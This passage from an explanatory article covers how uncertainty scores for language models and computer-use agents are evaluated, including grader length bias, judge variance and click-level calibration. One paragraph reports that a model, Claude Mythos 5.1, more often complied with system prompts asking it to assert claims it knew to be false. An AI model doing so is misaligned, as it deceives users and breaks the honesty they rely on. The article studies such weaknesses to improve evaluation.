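The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities $p_i$, each below 1, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. Perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \ln p_i)$, corrects for this by averaging over the $L$ tokens. The two measures can rank answers differently. An answer of two tokens at 80% each has a sequence probability of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.25, while an answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a sequence probability of 0.60 and a perplexity of 1.05. The longer answer is therefore more uncertain by sequence probability but less uncertain by perplexity.

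Other scores compare several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers are pneumonia, worded differently, and three are collapsed lung, the entropy is 0.88 bits. As with an ensemble, the score is zero if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is, or show it its own answer and measure the probability it gives to the token "True". Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires graded answers, so it can learn the grader's mistakes.

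### When the grader prefers short answers

ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall. The usual grade, F1, combines the two. Computing AUROC requires labeling each answer right or wrong, so evaluators pick a threshold for the grade, often 0.5.

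*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) found that most reference answers in popular question sets are only one or two words long. An answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. If the reference is "pneumonia", the answer "Pneumonia" gets 1, but "This film most likely shows pneumonia" gets 0.29 and fails, as does every correct answer longer than three words. Longer references can let wrong answers pass. If the reference is "The film shows pneumonia", the answer "The film shows tuberculosis" shares three of its four words and passes with 0.75.

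A grader that rejects long answers gives an unfair advantage to any uncertainty score that rises with length. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long, so length is useless as an uncertainty score. A second score is unrelated to length and has an AUROC of 0.70. The table shows what an evaluator would measure if the grader wrongly rejected 40 of the right answers.

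| Grader | AUROC of length | AUROC of the second score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Rejects 40 right answers at random | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Rejects 40 long right answers | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In the last row, 90 of the 140 answers marked wrong are long, compared with 10 of the 60 marked right. Length now appears to detect errors better than the score that actually detects them.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyse both kinds of mistake. Let $r$ be the share of answers marked right that are right, and $w$ the share marked wrong that are wrong. If the mistakes have no connection with the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

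$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (r + w - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Random mistakes pull all the scores towards 0.5 by the same factor, which does not change their order as long as the factor is positive. If the mistakes correlate with a score, there is no common factor and the order can change.

Even random mistakes become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the grader gets a random 10% of its decisions wrong. It then rejects 90 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so half of the apparent errors aren't errors. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure about 0.65. (A simpler formula from Ielanskyi and colleagues would put it at 0.74, but that formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common.)

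Santilli and colleagues also looked for length bias in practice. They combined eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, on four question sets and four language models, and asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the scores. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, did well under graders based on shared words or on similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It came last under graders that use another language model to compare the answer with the reference.

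Four people graded each of 450 answers to test which automatic graders were reliable. The language-model judges matched the human grades best. Some of the older graders, at thresholds taken from published work, matched them no better than chance. ROUGE-L recall came third and does not depend on the length of the answer, but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers, such as "pneumonia, tuberculosis or a tumour".

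The four models are old and small, with about seven billion weights each, so the effect may differ in size for current models. But the algebra applies to any model, and to any property that affects both the grader and the score. For example, a judge might grade answers in an assured style more generously, which would make stated confidence look more reliable than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn in particular against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty score.

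### Choosing the grader, choosing the winner

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could gain by picking a convenient grader. They counted how often each uncertainty score ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first under an average of several language-model judges and then under whichever grader gave it the best results.

| Score | In the top three with averaged judges | With the most favourable grader |
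|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Sequence probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

A reader who saw only the last column might conclude that any of these is a leading method. This can happen without anyone cheating, because each grader has a precedent in the literature.

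A language-model judge isn't enough by itself, because its verdict can change with its instructions or from one run to the next. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately under several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges cut the standard deviation roughly in half, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

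Some tasks can be graded exactly by a program, which can run generated code against a set of tests or check whether a text has the required number of words. On a collection of such writing tasks, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of uncertainty scores that exact grading gave, because a correct text need not resemble the reference at all. Only the largest judges, with instructions adapted to the task, produced rankings that correlated with it. Exact grading also changes which methods look good. Simple scores were competitive on code and constrained writing, and no score was best on every kind of task. Dividing scores by the length of the output made them worse in nearly all the error-detection tests.

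Code tests still depend on the skill of whoever wrote them, and a program can pass them all and fail on another input. But these grading errors are less likely to vary with the length of the answer.

### What is unfamiliar to a model that has read so much?

The developer of our classifier knows that a knee film is out-of-distribution because every training film showed a chest. An outside evaluator of a language model usually doesn't know what its training data contained. The data may include the subject, a similar question, or the test question and its answer. In the last case, the model's confidence may be justified on the test but not on new questions.

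Evaluators therefore build unfamiliar text artificially. Ielanskyi and colleagues used questions with unknown or controversial answers, and questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. Both are questionable substitutes. A model was probably trained on a lot of text about whether there is life on other planets, so the question is familiar even though the answer is unknown. The correct response to an unanswerable question is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, so an evaluation should reward rather than penalize a model that gives this response with high confidence.

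They also shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and checked whether uncertainty rose too. This resembles testing image networks on blurred photographs, but the correct answer may no longer apply once the words are shuffled, and the test doesn't check whether the model's answer is right. The results differed noticeably from those of the other tests. Dividing by length now helped, and the length of the answer was itself a strong score. A developer who chose a score by this test could easily end up with one that is poor at catching wrong answers.

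### What do recent results for frontier models measure?

In reports on the most capable models, "calibration", "hallucination" and "honesty" refer to things that are easy to confuse. The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, an independent test of factual recall, but 15th for its non-hallucination rate. That rate depends on how often a model answers wrongly when it could have said it didn't know.

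Suppose Model X gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 32 wrong and declines 8. It answered wrongly on 80% of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Model Y gets only 40 right, but gets 12 wrong and declines 48, so its figure is 20%. Model X does better on accuracy but worse on the second measure. Each result is a single point on a risk-coverage curve, at whatever threshold the model uses for declining. Neither model gave a probability, so we can't tell from these counts whether its stated confidence would match how often it is right. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5, and that model's rank may not apply to its successors.

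Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes participants working with the model on research problems about rare-earth metals and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Anthropic concluded that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", since it tended to overestimate how new a minor variation on existing work was. This conclusion is a useful warning for anyone who wants research ideas from the model, but it is a qualitative judgement of written work, not a comparison of stated probabilities with outcomes, and experts may disagree about what is new.

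Another weakness of stated confidence is that instructions can change it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, more often complying with system prompts (standing instructions from whoever runs a service) that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. This finding is about honesty, but a model that asserts falsehoods on request may also overstate its confidence on request. A calibration test should therefore use the same system prompt as the product.

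### Uncertainty about a click

An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the print menu", and outputs the position of its next click. Clicks are much easier to grade than prose, because each one either lands inside the target's box or misses it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used this to compare 27 uncertainty scores on four data sets and four open models: UI-TARS, POINTS-GUI and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The models' accuracy ranged from 15% to 96%. The paper also ran the tests on three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with only eight of the scores, because the developers don't give access to the internal activity from which the other scores are calculated.

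The main measure was AUROC for detecting wrong clicks. The researchers also measured calibration, how well each score worked for deciding which clicks to withhold, and how well it predicted how far a click missed. They used 20% of each data set for any fitting, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Enlarging the target boxes by 5 or 10 pixels never changed which score was best for an open model.

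Probes and other scores based on the models' internal activity had the best AUROC in 13 of the 16 combinations of open model and data set. But they had the advantage of learning from labelled clicks in the same data set they were tested on, whereas most of the scores they were compared with used no labels. Kumar and colleagues didn't test how well a probe fitted to one data set works on another.

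They did test whether the ranking of the scores carries over, which matters to anyone who uses one set of labelled clicks to pick a score and then applies it elsewhere.

| What changes between choosing a score and using it | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The data set, with the same open model | 0.79 |
| The open model, with the same data set | 0.69 |
| From the larger Qwen model to a commercial one, with the same data set | 0.08 |

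Varying the amount of data used for fitting from 10% to 50% of a data set hardly changed the rankings, with average correlations of 0.98 for the open models and 0.92 for the commercial ones.

The 0.08 is an average of 12 correlations that range from −0.76 to 0.88, each imprecise because it is computed from only eight scores. The average's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.37. The small number of scores doesn't explain the drop, because the same eight scores had an average correlation of 0.62 between open models on the same data set. A developer who can't see inside a commercial model therefore shouldn't choose an uncertainty score by testing an open one.

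Rankings didn't transfer well among the commercial models either, and the results for stated confidence show why. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence when the model reports its confidence as a number along with its click.

| Data set | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| OSWorld-G | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
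| UI-Vision | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

On ScreenSpot-V2, Gemini's stated confidence fell into two groups. It averaged about 94% on 125 clicks, of which 95% were right, and practically zero on 148 clicks, of which 2% were right. Gemini's uncertainty estimates were excellent, even though it missed more than half of its targets. But the smaller Qwen model hit 88% of the targets in the same data set, so the test format may have caused many of Gemini's misses, and such misses may be unusually easy to recognise. All three developers have since released newer models, and the table provides little evidence about them.

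A high AUROC also didn't guarantee a useful safety margin. Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction to draw a disk around each click that should contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. For the open models on ScreenSpot-Pro, which consists of crowded professional software, fixed-size disks needed radii of 833 to 1,547 pixels. Disks that large cover much of the screen, so a user can't use them to see which button is at risk. Scaling the disks by an uncertainty score shrank them, but they could still be large. In one case on another data set, the reduction was from 743 to 481 pixels.

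For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, the disks contained the target's centre 88.4% of the time instead of 90%. Kumar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the fitting data and the test data, but the cause may be simpler. Their formula uses the plain 90th percentile of the distances in the fitting data. If the fitting data had 60 clicks, a fifth of a 300-item test like the one they describe for Gemini on ScreenSpot-V2, the 90th percentile is about the 54th smallest distance. A new click's distance is equally likely to fall in any of 61 places in the ranking, so the expected coverage is 54/61, or 88.5%, even without a mismatch.

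The best score also depended on what the user wanted to prevent. For the open models, only 2 of 16 combinations had the same best score for detecting wrong clicks and for predicting how far they missed. Distance in pixels only partly reflects how serious an error is, because missing a button by a few pixels may do nothing, while clicking "delete" instead of "save" may be impossible to undo.

### From a click to a task

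All of these results are for single clicks, and a task may need twenty. Suppose two agents each report 98% confidence in every step and are right on 98% of their steps, so both are perfectly calibrated step by step. The first agent's mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, so it finishes $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of its tasks. The second agent misunderstands 2% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the others, so it finishes 98% of its tasks.

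No test of individual steps can distinguish these agents. The evaluator needs the joint probability that all twenty steps are right, just as it took two tosses to distinguish the fair coin from the one with identical sides. Multiplying the step confidences would give the correct probability for the first agent but a badly wrong one for the second. Real agents are harder still to evaluate because they can detect and correct some mistakes, and a wrong click can take them to a screen unlike any in the test data.

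An agent can also be justifiably confident in each step of a wrong plan. Suppose it should delete old drafts but mistakes the final versions for drafts. It may still hit every button it aims at, so its uncertainty about each click should be low, and checking each click against the agent's own plan would support that low uncertainty. Only a check against what the user wanted would reveal the error.

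Checking an agent's confidence on whole tasks takes much more data than checking it on single clicks, because each task gives only one outcome. Three hundred clicks might come from 15 tasks of 20 clicks each. If the agent claims a 90% chance of success on each task, the success rate measured over 15 tasks has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would require judging the results of about 225 tasks, which would involve 4,500 clicks.
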